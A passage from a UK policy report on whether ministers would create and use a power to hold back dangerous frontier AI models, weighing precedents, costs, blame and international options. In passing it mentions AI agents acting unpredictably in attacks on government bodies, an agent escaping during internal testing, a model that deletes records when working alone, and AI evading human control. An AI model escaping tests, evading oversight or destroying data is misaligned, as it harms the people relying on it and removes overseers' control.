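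DCMS replies that there will be significant scrutiny because both Houses must approve the regulations listing who can receive a direction. But Parliament would vote only on the list of customers, not on a decision to block a particular model. MPs also cannot amend regulations, and the Commons almost never rejects them. A small group of MPs with security clearance could examine the secret directions without revealing them, which would answer Spencer's question better than a vote on the list.

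The government says it needs broad powers because cyber threats move quickly. DCMS argues that if ministers couldn't add organisations through regulations, they might have to pass a new Act while a dangerous supplier remained in place. It says that limiting the power to essential activities sets "a high bar", but the minister decides what is essential, so the bar is lower than it sounds. Lord Clement-Jones wanted at least eight weeks of public consultation before ministers made broad regulations or gave general directions, with a shorter period in urgent cases. He exempted security directions to a specific organisation, so even he accepted that some orders have to be fast and private.

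Smith worries about delayed access and gives the example of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Researchers had just used OpenAI's tools to find a serious flaw in it. If one contract with an energy company exposed a developer to British inspections, the developer might sell such tools to energy companies last.

That would hurt the organisations the bill is supposed to protect. However, the developers most likely to face British inspections already let AISI test their models, so the extra burden might be small if the regulations relied on the same tests. The October package would also restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This may reassure a company worried about where its secrets would end up, unless it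 wanted to keep them from the US government.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the cyber minister who tabled the August amendments, told Martin that the powers "mean we can act before a threat materialises ...". Supporters of a release hold make much the same argument about frontier models.

### Would a partial power lead to a full one?

The bill shows that Burnham's ministers support some binding powers over AI. They proposed the powers in it while refusing a kill switch and, later, a general duty to test. The difference is partly in how the powers are presented. Voters understand why the government would protect a hospital's computers, and few MPs want to argue against it. The Cabinet Office described the October changes as better protection for hospitals and utilities, and hardly mentioned that they might affect Anthropic or OpenAI.

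A vendor-related direction lets ministers act without directly ordering an American company to do anything. The direction binds a British organisation that is used to regulation, and the developer breaks no law by launching its model. The government says it is targeting suppliers with ties to hostile states, but the amendments do not limit the power to them. Using the power on an American model would mean declaring an ally's product a risk to national security, which Washington might resent more than a short delay on safety grounds.

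These powers could eventually make a wider hold easier to introduce. Officials would gain experience examining foreign models under British law, and developers would get used to the inspections. If companies kept selling to hospitals and energy firms, Reynolds would find it harder to argue that a legal duty drives models away. A later Act could then extend the existing tests and penalties to public launches.

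In the next year or two, the bill is more likely to reduce the pressure for a hold. Narayan has promised to legislate wherever necessary, and ministers will be able to say they have done so. A Labour MP who is worried about AI but reluctant to rebel can vote for the cyber bill and feel Parliament has acted. Conservatives who would support a hold only as a security measure may also think the new powers are enough. Once the bill becomes law, campaigners will lose their most suitable opportunity in Parliament to propose a hold.

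The cyber bill has not satisfied the MPs who have studied frontier AI most closely. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report in November, after ministers had tabled both sets of amendments, and still listed the lack of a power to stop deployment as a gap in British law.

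## If ministers had the power, would they use it?

Ministers would probably use a release hold rarely, and more often as a threat than as an order. They would be most willing to stop a launch if American officials shared their worries, or if British voters could already see the harm. They would find it much harder to act alone against an American model over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. Doing so would also often be a bad decision, because attackers abroad would still have the model.

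### Why might a power lie unused?

MPs can vote for a power and say they have acted on AI without any company immediately losing sales. The political difficulty comes later, when a minister who uses the power has to defend the evidence and answer objections from the American ambassador. Narayan's promise in October 2026 to use "every power at our disposal" was easier to make because none of those powers could stop a launch.

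Ofcom has a similar power under the Online Safety Act. It can ask a court to make internet providers block a site in Britain. By January 2026 it had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms under the Act and issued six fines, and some high-risk sites were no longer available to British users. But Ofcom (2026) called blocking "a significant regulatory intervention", because it cuts people off from services and information. Blocking a leading AI model would be a bigger step than blocking an obscure pornography site, because millions of people would use the model every day.

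Ministers can also leave a power unused because developers fix flaws to avoid an order. The official record would look the same if ministers were too nervous to act, so counting holds would be a poor way to judge the law.

Ministers also find it easier to use a power when they have chosen the target first. In 2020 they decided to remove Huawei from British networks, then wrote a law to do it and issued orders less than a year after the law took effect. By contrast, Parliament would create a release-hold power before anyone knew which model it might stop.

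### How have ministers handled earlier confrontations?

British governments have had three prominent disputes with large technology companies since 2020 in which the United States took a strong position.

| | Huawei, 2020 | Apple, 2025 | Grok, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | US sanctions on Huawei's chip supply | Encryption that kept data from British investigators | Sexualised images of women and children |
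| Legal power | No dedicated power at first, then a 2021 Act | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| US reaction | Wanted a ban | Objected | Threatened to respond if Britain banned X |
| Outcome | Ban on new 5G equipment and removal by 2027 | Britain dropped its demand for Americans' data, but made a narrower one | X restricted the tool, and Ofcom did not seek to block the site |
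| Time taken | 60 days from sanctions to ban, then 27 months to binding orders | Seven months to the concession, with litigation continuing in August 2026 | Nine days to X's change, with Ofcom's case still open in October |

In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of the core of Britain's 5G mobile networks, but let it supply up to 35% of the outer parts, such as masts. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, thought it could manage the risk. American officials disagreed, and 42 American lawmakers wrote to two Commons committees asking for the decision to be reversed. In March, 38 Conservative MPs rebelled over the policy, but the government won the vote.

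Then, on 15 May, Washington restricted Huawei's use of American technology to design and make chips. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer guarantee the security of Huawei's future equipment. On 14 July ministers announced that operators could not buy new 5G equipment from Huawei after the end of the year and would have until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* presents the ban as a response to technical advice. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, wrote that ministers had given in to the United States and their own backbenchers. President Trump claimed credit for persuading many countries, "myself for the most part", according to City A.M.'s *Trump on UK's Huawei U-turn*, while the health secretary, Matt Hancock, denied that Trump alone was responsible. All of these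 accounts are probably partly true, because the Americans had created the technical problem that changed the NCSC's advice. The Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) accepted the technical reasoning, but said the risk to Britain's alliances should have led ministers to start removing Huawei sooner.

Warman (2020), in *Telecommunications*, told Parliament that the decision could cost the industry up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Vodafone had estimated that a delay of 18 to 24 months would cost the economy between £4.5 billion and £6.8 billion. Ericsson, which stood to sell replacement equipment, reportedly disputed the estimated cost of removal. Ministers deciding on a release hold should likewise expect the affected developer to give a high figure for the cost and its rivals a low one.

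Johnson's ministers also accepted the risk of Chinese retaliation. British governments will therefore sometimes delay an important technology even when doing so is expensive and annoys a major power. But these ministers had US support, and they gave operators plenty of time. The government sent binding orders to 35 operators only in October 2022, and it relaxed two interim deadlines because some networks might have failed, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that the regulator was still collecting information on operators' progress in April 2026.

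**Apple.** In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to make sure it could hand over data that customers had encrypted on its iCloud storage service. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* explains that it is a crime for a company to reveal such an order. Newspapers found out anyway, and Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from Britain that February. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that, according to a court filing, the order covered iCloud users worldwide.

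Trump compared Britain's demand for access to Apple users' encrypted data to something China would do. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, his director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped its demand for access to Americans' data. She had worked on the issue for months with Trump and Vice-President JD Vance, according to Reuters' *US spy chief Gabbard says UK agreed to drop 'backdoor' mandate* (2025). Bloomberg's *UK Drops Demand for Apple Encryption ‘Backdoor’ on Americans* (2025) noted that the concession removed a source of tension while the two governments were trying to finish a trade deal.

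Britain only partly backed down, though people often remember this as a surrender. The Home Office later issued a second order limited to British users, as Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reported. By withdrawing the feature from Britain, Apple seems in effect to have complied with the original demand there, as The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* points out. Apple went back to the tribunal that hears such cases, and in August 2026 the tribunal notified campaign groups of a second complaint, according to Liberty (2026).

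A release hold would affect only British users from the start, so Washington might object to it less than it did to the Apple order. But ministers could not keep a hold secret, because customers would notice the model had not arrived. A hold would also lack a sponsor like the Home Office, which works with police and intelligence agencies that want suspects' data every week. No British agency needs to stop AI launches to do its daily work, and AISI has good reasons to stay friendly with the developers.

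In early January 2026 people on the social media platform X were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By then X had limited the image tool to paying subscribers. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called that restriction an insult to victims. Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, said a new offence of creating such images would take effect that week, and warned that the investigation "must not take months and months".

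Ministers also talked openly about blocking. Kendall said the government would fully support Ofcom if it decided to use that power, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*. An American official, Sarah Rogers, replied that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X, and the State Department was reportedly considering travel bans on British officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X*. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, DW reported. The government claimed "vindication", according to BBC News' *X to stop Grok AI from undressing images of real people* (2026).

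British ministers cannot take all the credit, because others complained too. The formal process has also been much slower than the political one, and Ofcom's investigation is still open even though Kendall's department no longer exists. *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Ofcom said in late January it would have to clear a high bar before asking a court to block X. In February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding against X (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

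The Labour backbencher Jess Asato chose not to rely on the regulator. She sued xAI in June over data protection and the misuse of private information, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

### What can three cases show?

The government went furthest against Huawei, when Washington wanted it to act. It dropped part of its demand to Apple after Washington objected. It kept up the pressure over Grok despite an American threat, probably because the images were obviously vile and voters were angry. But X changed the tool before anyone had to decide whether to block the site. So it seems that American objections make British ministers more cautious, and that strong public feeling can partly offset this.

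We can't conclude much more than that from three cases. They differ in too many ways, including the company's nationality, the secrecy of the order and the kind of harm, for anyone to isolate the effect of American pressure. All three happened while Trump was president, but under prime ministers other than Burnham. All three also became famous. If a minister once persuaded a developer to change a product with a private phone call, there may be no public record of it.

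None of the three cases involved an unreleased product either. Huawei's equipment was already on British masts, Apple's customers were already using its encryption, and Grok's victims could describe what had happened to them. A minister who wanted to delay a new model would have only a test result and a prediction. The Grok case suggests how much harder it would be to act on that evidence. Ofcom had not made a provisional finding after nine months, even with victims, a clear criminal offence and the support of ministers.

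### What would ministers do two weeks before a launch?

Suppose Parliament has given ministers the power to delay a launch for up to four weeks after a serious test result. AISI then reports that a new American model can break into the kind of network that many British hospitals use, with very little help from the user. The developer, which plans to launch the model worldwide in two weeks, disputes the finding and says its safeguards will block almost every request to do this.

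Most of the two weeks would pass before ministers met. AISI would want to repeat the test, government lawyers would want the developer's reply in writing, and someone would have to ask CAISI whether its testers had found the same thing. Burnham's Cabinet committee on AI would then meet with perhaps four days left.

| Choice | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The developer, and British customers who want the model on launch day | Anyone an attacker harms with it |
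| Ask for a worldwide delay | Hospitals everywhere, if the developer agrees | The developer, which loses sales while rivals catch up |
| Order a hold in Britain | People at risk from misuse inside Britain, and rival developers | British startups and defenders, and possibly exporters if Washington retaliates |

Ministers could still do some useful things without intervening in the launch. The NCSC could privately warn hospitals about the weaknesses the model had exploited, and hospitals could fix some of them before launch day. Ministers would like this option because it would offend nobody. But hospitals are slow to update their systems, and they would have only two weeks.

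Asking for a delay could achieve the most, because a developer that agreed to wait everywhere would keep the model from attackers in every country, which no British order can do. The developer would have reason to take the request seriously, since ministers could order a hold and AISI might publish its result, which American customers would also read. The developer might still refuse, or offer to delay only in Britain. It might also prolong discussions until launch day, so ministers would need to set a deadline of a few days.

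An order would stop the official British launch, but a determined criminal in Britain could still open an account through a foreign address, and attackers abroad would not need to hide their location. A hospital trust would obey the law and wait, so the order would restrict defenders more than attackers.

A trusted-access release to British defenders would help, but a list of trusted organisations would leave out most of the country. Dental practices and small councils are also targets, and they usually depend on IT contractors that nobody would think to include.

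### When would a hold be worth it?

A simple test can help with this decision. A hold is worthwhile if:

*chance of harm × size of harm × share the hold would prevent > cost of delay + cost of lost access + cost of US retaliation*

The left side is the harm to Britain that the hold would avoid on average. The share matters most and is the easiest part to overestimate. A four-week hold prevents harm only if somebody uses the four weeks, for example to strengthen the model's safeguards or repair hospital systems. Otherwise it mostly postpones the harm. The last two costs are also averages, so a 3% chance of losing £1 billion in trade counts as £30 million.

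All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance that launching the hospital-hacking model on schedule leads to an attack that costs Britain £10 billion. The expected harm is £200 million. A UK-only hold would prevent perhaps 10% of it, because most likely attackers are abroad, so it would save £20 million. Suppose the hold would also cost £30 million from the delay to British users, £20 million from the risk of losing access to later models, and £30 million from the risk of American retaliation. It would then cost £80 million to save £20 million, so ministers should not order it.

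The answer changes if the United States joins the hold. A joint hold might prevent 70% of the harm, since it would keep the model out of its largest market and most developers would not launch it elsewhere against the US government's wishes. It would not prevent all the harm, because another company might soon release a model with the same skills. The delay would still hurt Britain, but Britain would have little reason to fear losing access or facing retaliation.

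| Invented example | Share prevented | Harm avoided | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-only hold on a model that is good at hacking | 10% | £20 million | £80 million | £60 million loss |
| Joint US-UK hold on the same model | 70% | £140 million | £30 million | £110 million gain |
| UK-only hold on an unreliable AI agent | 60% | £120 million | £80 million | £40 million gain |

With these numbers, a UK-only hold is worthwhile if it prevents more than 40% of the harm, and a joint hold is worthwhile if it prevents more than 15%. A voluntary worldwide delay would be worth at least as much as a joint hold, so ministers should first ask the developer for one, even if they expect a refusal.

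The third row covers a model that is no help to hackers but sometimes deletes records when it works alone for a long time. Most of the damage to Britain would come from British companies that installed it. A British order could prevent much of that damage, so it makes more sense for Britain to act alone here than against a model that helps hackers.

Biological weapons are the most difficult case. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the amateur could be anywhere and the disease would still reach Britain. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so keeping the model from British users might remove only a tiny share of the risk. The possible harm is so large that even that reduction could be worthwhile, but ministers would achieve far more by using the evidence of the model's danger to persuade Washington to act with them.

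The result of the test depends on the chance of harm, which would be very uncertain. If it were 0.4% instead of 2%, the expected harm would fall to £40 million. Even the joint hold would then fail the test, because it would save only £28 million and cost £30 million. AISI can measure how often a model completes a hacking task, but it cannot say with any confidence whether the chance of a disastrous attack is 2% or 0.4%, so ministers could reasonably use either figure.

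The downsides of a hold are uncertain too. GovAI found that companies have withheld or delayed only 7% of past releases in Britain, but none of those releases faced a hold. The harm from another interruption to AISI's early access, like the one in September 2026, would be hard to estimate, because the main effect would be that Britain knew less about the next dangerous model.

A first hold would also affect later ones. Developers would take AISI's next warning more seriously if it turned out to be right, but would cite the mistake for years if the model proved harmless. Ministers should therefore require stronger evidence for the first hold than the arithmetic alone suggests.

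### Who would get the blame?

Ministers would also consider their own careers. If they allowed a launch and a disaster followed, an inquiry would find AISI's warning and ask who had read it. Few ministers would want it to conclude that delaying the model could have saved lives. The official Covid-19 inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the pandemic in November 2025, when it found that locking England down a week earlier in March 2020 could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in the first wave.

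This fear would normally make ministers too cautious, but a UK-only hold on a frontier model would be unusually easy to criticise because people in Britain could see Americans using the product every day. If nothing terrible happened in the United States during the four weeks, newspapers would call the hold needless, even if the developer had used the time to fix a real flaw. The developer could also put journalists in touch with disappointed British customers.

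Timing also gives ministers a reason to let the launch go ahead. Complaints about a hold would start within hours, while a disaster might take months to happen and an inquiry years to report. The Covid inquiry published its findings more than five years after the first lockdown, when Boris Johnson had been out of office for three. Investigators might never prove which model an attacker had used. If a hold worked, nobody could point to the attack it had prevented. If a foreign gang attacked a hospital anyway, ministers would look obstructive and ineffective.

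Having the power would change who gets the blame. At present, a minister could tell an inquiry that the law gave the government no way to stop the launch. If the law allowed a hold, ministers would lose that excuse, and every launch that followed an AISI warning would be the government's decision. This may be one reason ministers have not been keen to take the power.

Asking for a delay is the safest choice politically. If the developer agrees, ministers can claim a success, as they did over Grok. If it refuses and something goes wrong, they can say they tried, though critics would ask why they didn't use their power to order a hold. Most ministers would probably ask first, and order a hold only if the developer refused and the evidence was too alarming to ignore. An American warning about the same model would make a hold much easier to order, because Burnham could present it as an allied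 decision.

Parliament could give the decision to a regulator instead. Kendall demanded tough action against X but left the hardest choice to Ofcom, which protected her from some of the blame and Ofcom from accusations of political interference. But a regulator could not issue a provisional finding, wait for the company's reply and defend its decision in court within two weeks. The law would need a much faster procedure that left the full argument until after the launch date.

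Another design would start a short hold automatically when AISI reported a danger above a published threshold, unless a minister cancelled it in writing. Ministers who avoided the decision would then delay the launch by default, and any who let it go ahead would leave a signed record. Developers would strongly oppose this, since a single test result could delay their launch. It would also effectively make AISI's scientists regulators, and they might worry about blame as much as ministers do.

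## What could change the government's position?

A US law that let American officials block dangerous models would probably do the most to change the government's position, because it would weaken the reason ministers give for refusing a release hold. A serious incident in Britain could change it faster, but only if voters could see that delaying a particular model would have prevented the harm. Public opinion and the G20 talks are weaker influences. So far the warnings of 2026 have led to more money for cyber defence and a plan for global standards, but the government has not proposed a British power over launches.

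### Have the attacks of 2026 changed ministers' minds?

The AI agents behind the attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada came from American companies. The Australian case reportedly involved an OpenAI agent and a public health body. Breese describes the agents as acting unpredictably, which raises doubts about whether the companies can control their products, even when no criminal is involved.

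In late November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions to over 20 million people. The Prime Minister's Office said that investigations were continuing, but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC that month than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so the increase could be from a very low level, and some of it may come from victims getting better at recognising when attackers have used AI.

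Burnham also told MPs that the world was approaching a "tipping point", when AI could improve itself without human direction. In the letter he read from, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the directors also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

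Burnham's response was mostly about defence. He ordered an urgent investigation into the DWP attack and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, and promised a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The government also said it would amend the cyber bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services, so the bill would not yet guarantee tougher rules for the DWP.

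This response makes sense because a release hold might not have prevented any of these attacks. If an agent escapes during a company's internal tests, the model has not been released yet. The DWP's attackers may have used an old model or an open-weight one from China. Until investigators identify the tool, ministers can't say whether delaying its release would have helped.

The incident most likely to produce a hold is one where AISI finds a danger, the developer launches anyway, and the model then hurts people in Britain as AISI had predicted. Ministers would have to explain why they had no power to act on the warning. But if Britain delayed a new American model, and criminals then broke into British hospitals using a flaw the model could have found, few MPs would want to delay another.

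A disaster can lead to compulsory checks, but this can take years, as it did with British drug regulation. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies worldwide before its British distributor withdrew it in 1961. In 1963 the government set up a committee to assess new medicines, and drug companies promised not to sell any against its advice. Parliament did not make licensing compulsory until 1968, even though everyone knew thalidomide had caused the harm. AISI resembles the 1963 committee, except that AI companies have not promised to follow its advice.

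### What are the security chiefs asking for?

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has come closest among Britain's intelligence chiefs to calling for a hold. At the Doha Forum on 5 December, she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testers before release (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She also wanted crisis hotlines with China, and pointed out that AISI receives only 0.004% of global AI spending.

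Her main argument for early testing was that "released models cannot be recalled". This is true of open-weight models. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable in June, but by then someone may have used it to steal data or design a weapon. The argument also supports a hold, since a test before launch does little good if the developer ignores the result.

Metreweli did not ask for a hold, though. The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that she saw an urgent need for mechanisms to stop AI's capabilities surging beyond human control. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026) presents her speech mainly as a call for countries to act together. In the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (2026), she describes nations "throwing up walls around sovereign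 capability" as a form of withdrawal. (SIS, the Secret Intelligence Service, is MI6's formal name.) A minister could quote her to support testing and still agree with Reynolds that Britain should not legislate alone.

MI5, the domestic security service, has become more worried about AI over the past year. In October 2025 its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that might evade human control, as the House of Lords Library records. A year later he opened an AI threat centre. In his annual threat update that month, he described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. He does not appear to have called for compulsory testing or a power over launches.

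These warnings could help ministers present a hold as a security measure, which would make it easier for Conservatives to support and harder for companies to dismiss as hostility to business. But general warnings are less persuasive than specific advice. The NCSC's advice on Huawei changed policy because the agency focused on one supplier's equipment and stated what it could no longer guarantee. The equivalent for AI would be formal advice that the NCSC could not protect hospitals or power networks if a particular model launched on schedule.

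AISI is getting closer to that kind of evidence. Two OpenAI tools passed its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin. If AISI found that the next model could hack a realistic copy of a hospital network, and the NCSC advised ministers to seek a delay, Reynolds would have to answer a specific warning from the government's own experts. But because existing tools can already pass the current test, the NCSC would have to show that the new model would make the danger much worse.

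### Do voters want dangerous models delayed?

Polls suggest that most people in Britain support the idea behind a hold. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI, 87% said they would support a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems were safe before release, and 60% said they would ban the development of AI smarter than humans.

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025) comes closer to measuring support for a power to stop models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in late 2024. 88% said it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

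The similar results are reassuring because the sponsors have different aims, but both questions are easy to agree with. Hardly anyone opposes proof of safety in principle, and the wording "a risk of serious harm" implies that officials have identified the danger correctly. Neither question mentioned a drawback. A better test would be to ask people whether they would accept a four-week wait for a new model that Americans could already use, if British testers thought it was dangerous and its developer disagreed. Support would probably fall, though a majority might well remain in favour.

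Both surveys also predate the attacks of 2026 and the renewed arguments about a British testing law. The attacks may have increased support, but it was already too high to rise much. They could have had a larger effect on how important people consider the issue, which matters more to ministers.

The research company Ipsos regularly asks people to name the most important issues facing Britain, without giving them a list. In 2025 immigration, the economy and the NHS came near the top, and AI was far below them. A voter can therefore support a release hold without considering it when choosing a party. Ministers would gain few votes by introducing one, and they could lose votes over the economy if it led to a dispute with Washington that damaged exports.

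Public support would be more useful after ministers had decided to act. If a developer complained about a delay, Burnham could cite the polls, and Labour MPs would worry less about defending him. But voters would push him to act only if they cared about frontier AI as much as they cared about Grok's sexualised images in January. An attack on the DWP that stopped people's pensions for a month could make them care that much, even if its connection to a newly released model was weak.

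### What if Congress gives Washington the power?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in the paper mentioned earlier. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would ask of developers before a launch:

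| Proposal | Main difference from the others | What it could mean for a British hold |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Britain could follow American decisions, but would have few American standards to copy |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | AISI could test while the developer waited for American approval |
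| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, and could limit how fast capabilities grow | Britain could ask to share the evaluators' findings |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A bill normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome determined opposition, and President Trump could veto it. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, and the SAFE AI draft has only one Republican backer. Signs that Trump is becoming less hostile to binding safety rules therefore matter more than the number of bills.

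If one of them passed, Reynolds's access argument would become much weaker. Developers would already have to satisfy an American regulator, and many of the documents and tests could serve both countries. OpenAI would have little reason to avoid Britain over a duty it also faced in San Francisco. Companies would also worry less about the precedent, since the United States would already have set it. Washington would find it harder to object, especially if the American regulator was holding the same model.

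The same law could make a British hold seem unnecessary. Most frontier models come from the United States, so an American block would usually keep a dangerous model out of Britain too. A minister could reasonably ask why Parliament should spend months creating a power to block releases when the US government would act first and has far more influence over the companies.

An American regulator would still leave gaps. Depending on how Congress wrote the law, a block on American sales might not bar a company from launching abroad. The regulator would not usually cover Chinese models launched only in Britain. It would also judge risks mainly by their effect on Americans, as the White House did in September. A regulator in the same department that cut off Fable in June could even make Britain's access less secure, if the new law gave it more control over foreign releases.

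The timing of American and British decisions would also matter. If American approval takes six weeks and AISI can test the model during that time, a British check need not delay the launch. If AISI has to wait until American officials have finished, a three-week test would delay the British launch by three weeks. Ministers would need an agreement on sharing models before they could promise companies that a matched hold would add no delay.

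An American law might also come too late for Burnham's government to copy it in this Parliament. Most measures in the SAFE AI draft would only start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would start around December 2028, about eight months before the latest possible date for the next British general election. Ministers could legislate as soon as the American bill passed, but cautious ones would probably want to see it working first.

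### Could the G20 agree on testing before release?

Burnham prefers an international approach. At Labour's conference he promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He wanted this to lead to a "new global code". By 30 November the government was calling its proposed agreement on AI safety the Manchester Compact. AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, where Britain takes over the presidency from the United States.

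The compact's four guardrails include independent checks and the ability to step in when AI goes wrong, but they do not specify who should step in or whether that could include delaying a release. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that developers should think about how to concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors". That sounds more like trusted-access release than a hold, although a government might need a hold to enforce trusted access.

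The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has also asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, which would be more ambitious than a code. A convention is normally a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, while a code usually contains political promises that governments can ignore without breaking the law. Britain generally makes any necessary changes to its own law before ratifying a treaty, so a convention that required a power to stop dangerous launches would give ministers a strong reason to legislate for one. But Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024, and that did not lead to a frontier AI law.

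The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so an agreement could cover nearly all frontier developers. But the group decides by consensus, so any of the three could weaken the text, and it has no court to enforce its decisions. There is some basis for cooperation. Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Metreweli said in Doha that Britain's adversaries were often just as concerned about technological change.

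Burnham has also found some support among developers. He told MPs that people in the AI labs had said intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. Constantin reports that on the BBC programme where Reynolds rejected a testing law, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, called for a pause in AI training. A company might accept a delay more readily if all its rivals had to wait too, and an international agreement could ensure that.

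The Dumfries House Principles show how much AI companies will jointly support in public. King Charles brought AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private policy discussions, ran confidential talks afterwards. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes a framework that calls for "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the launch reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

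The principles would keep humans responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Launching a dangerous model is surely one of those decisions, but the human responsible could be the developer's chief executive. The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They are also vaguer than the companies' 2024 promise in Seoul not to deploy models that crossed their own risk thresholds.

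George Osborne, speaking for OpenAI, welcomed the principles and said developers had to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". A minister who asked OpenAI for a delay could quote that back to him. The company could still legally refuse, though doing so would be embarrassing.

International agreement would address Reynolds's point that no one country can deal with the problem. If ten countries gave testers three weeks before every major launch, a developer would lose little by including Britain, because it could avoid the wait only by giving up all ten markets. The talks could also delay a British law. A government trying to bring Trump into the Manchester Compact is unlikely to start an argument with him over an American model, so the presidency may give ministers a reason to wait for much of 2027.

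### Which kind of hold could ministers accept?

The four causes would not all lead to the same law. An attack on Britain would create demand for emergency powers, while an American law or an international agreement would make it easier to introduce checks that companies face elsewhere.

| Form of hold | What could make it acceptable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model while the US government blocks it | An American law | Does nothing if American officials clear a model that British testers think is dangerous |
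| Stop a launch in a security emergency | A serious attack, or formal advice from the NCSC | Ministers may not be sure there is an emergency until after the launch |
| Delay each major launch briefly for testing | An international agreement, with public support | Affects safe models as well as dangerous ones |

A hold that matched American action would be the easiest to reconcile with Reynolds's argument. Parliament could let ministers delay a model's release in Britain for as long as the American regulator blocked it in the United States. The US government would have little reason to object, and the developer would already face a delay in its largest market. However, the power would add very little, because few companies would release a model in Britain that their own government had just called dangerous. Its main value might be to give officials a procedure that Parliament could later extend.

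A last-resort security power would fit the way ministers already talk about AI. It would not affect ordinary launches, and after a major attack even MPs who dislike regulation might vote for it. To allow a release hold, the law would have to say clearly that ministers could act before a model was released, not only once harm was under way. It would also need a lower threshold than imminent harm, the threshold in Anthropic's leaked draft.

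A short delay for testing would do the most to give ministers the evidence they need. For example, the law could require a developer to give AISI a model 21 days before its British launch, and let the launch go ahead unless a minister extended the period. A company that already gave AISI three weeks would lose no time, but one that normally gave it five days would have to share the model 16 days earlier or launch later, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Companies would therefore resist this rule more than a power they expected ministers to use once in five years.

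The best design would probably combine a guaranteed testing period with a narrow power to extend it. The testing period would help AISI find a danger in time, and the extension would let ministers act on the finding. But this design would be harder to pass than either of the other two holds, because ministers would have to accept the compulsory testing that Reynolds has rejected.

Whichever form they chose, ministers would need to satisfy several groups at once by giving developers a fixed end date and a quick appeals process, giving British cyber defenders early access, and applying the same rules to Chinese companies as to American ones. Conservatives would find the power easier to support if it were limited to biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control.

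### What would show that ministers are moving?

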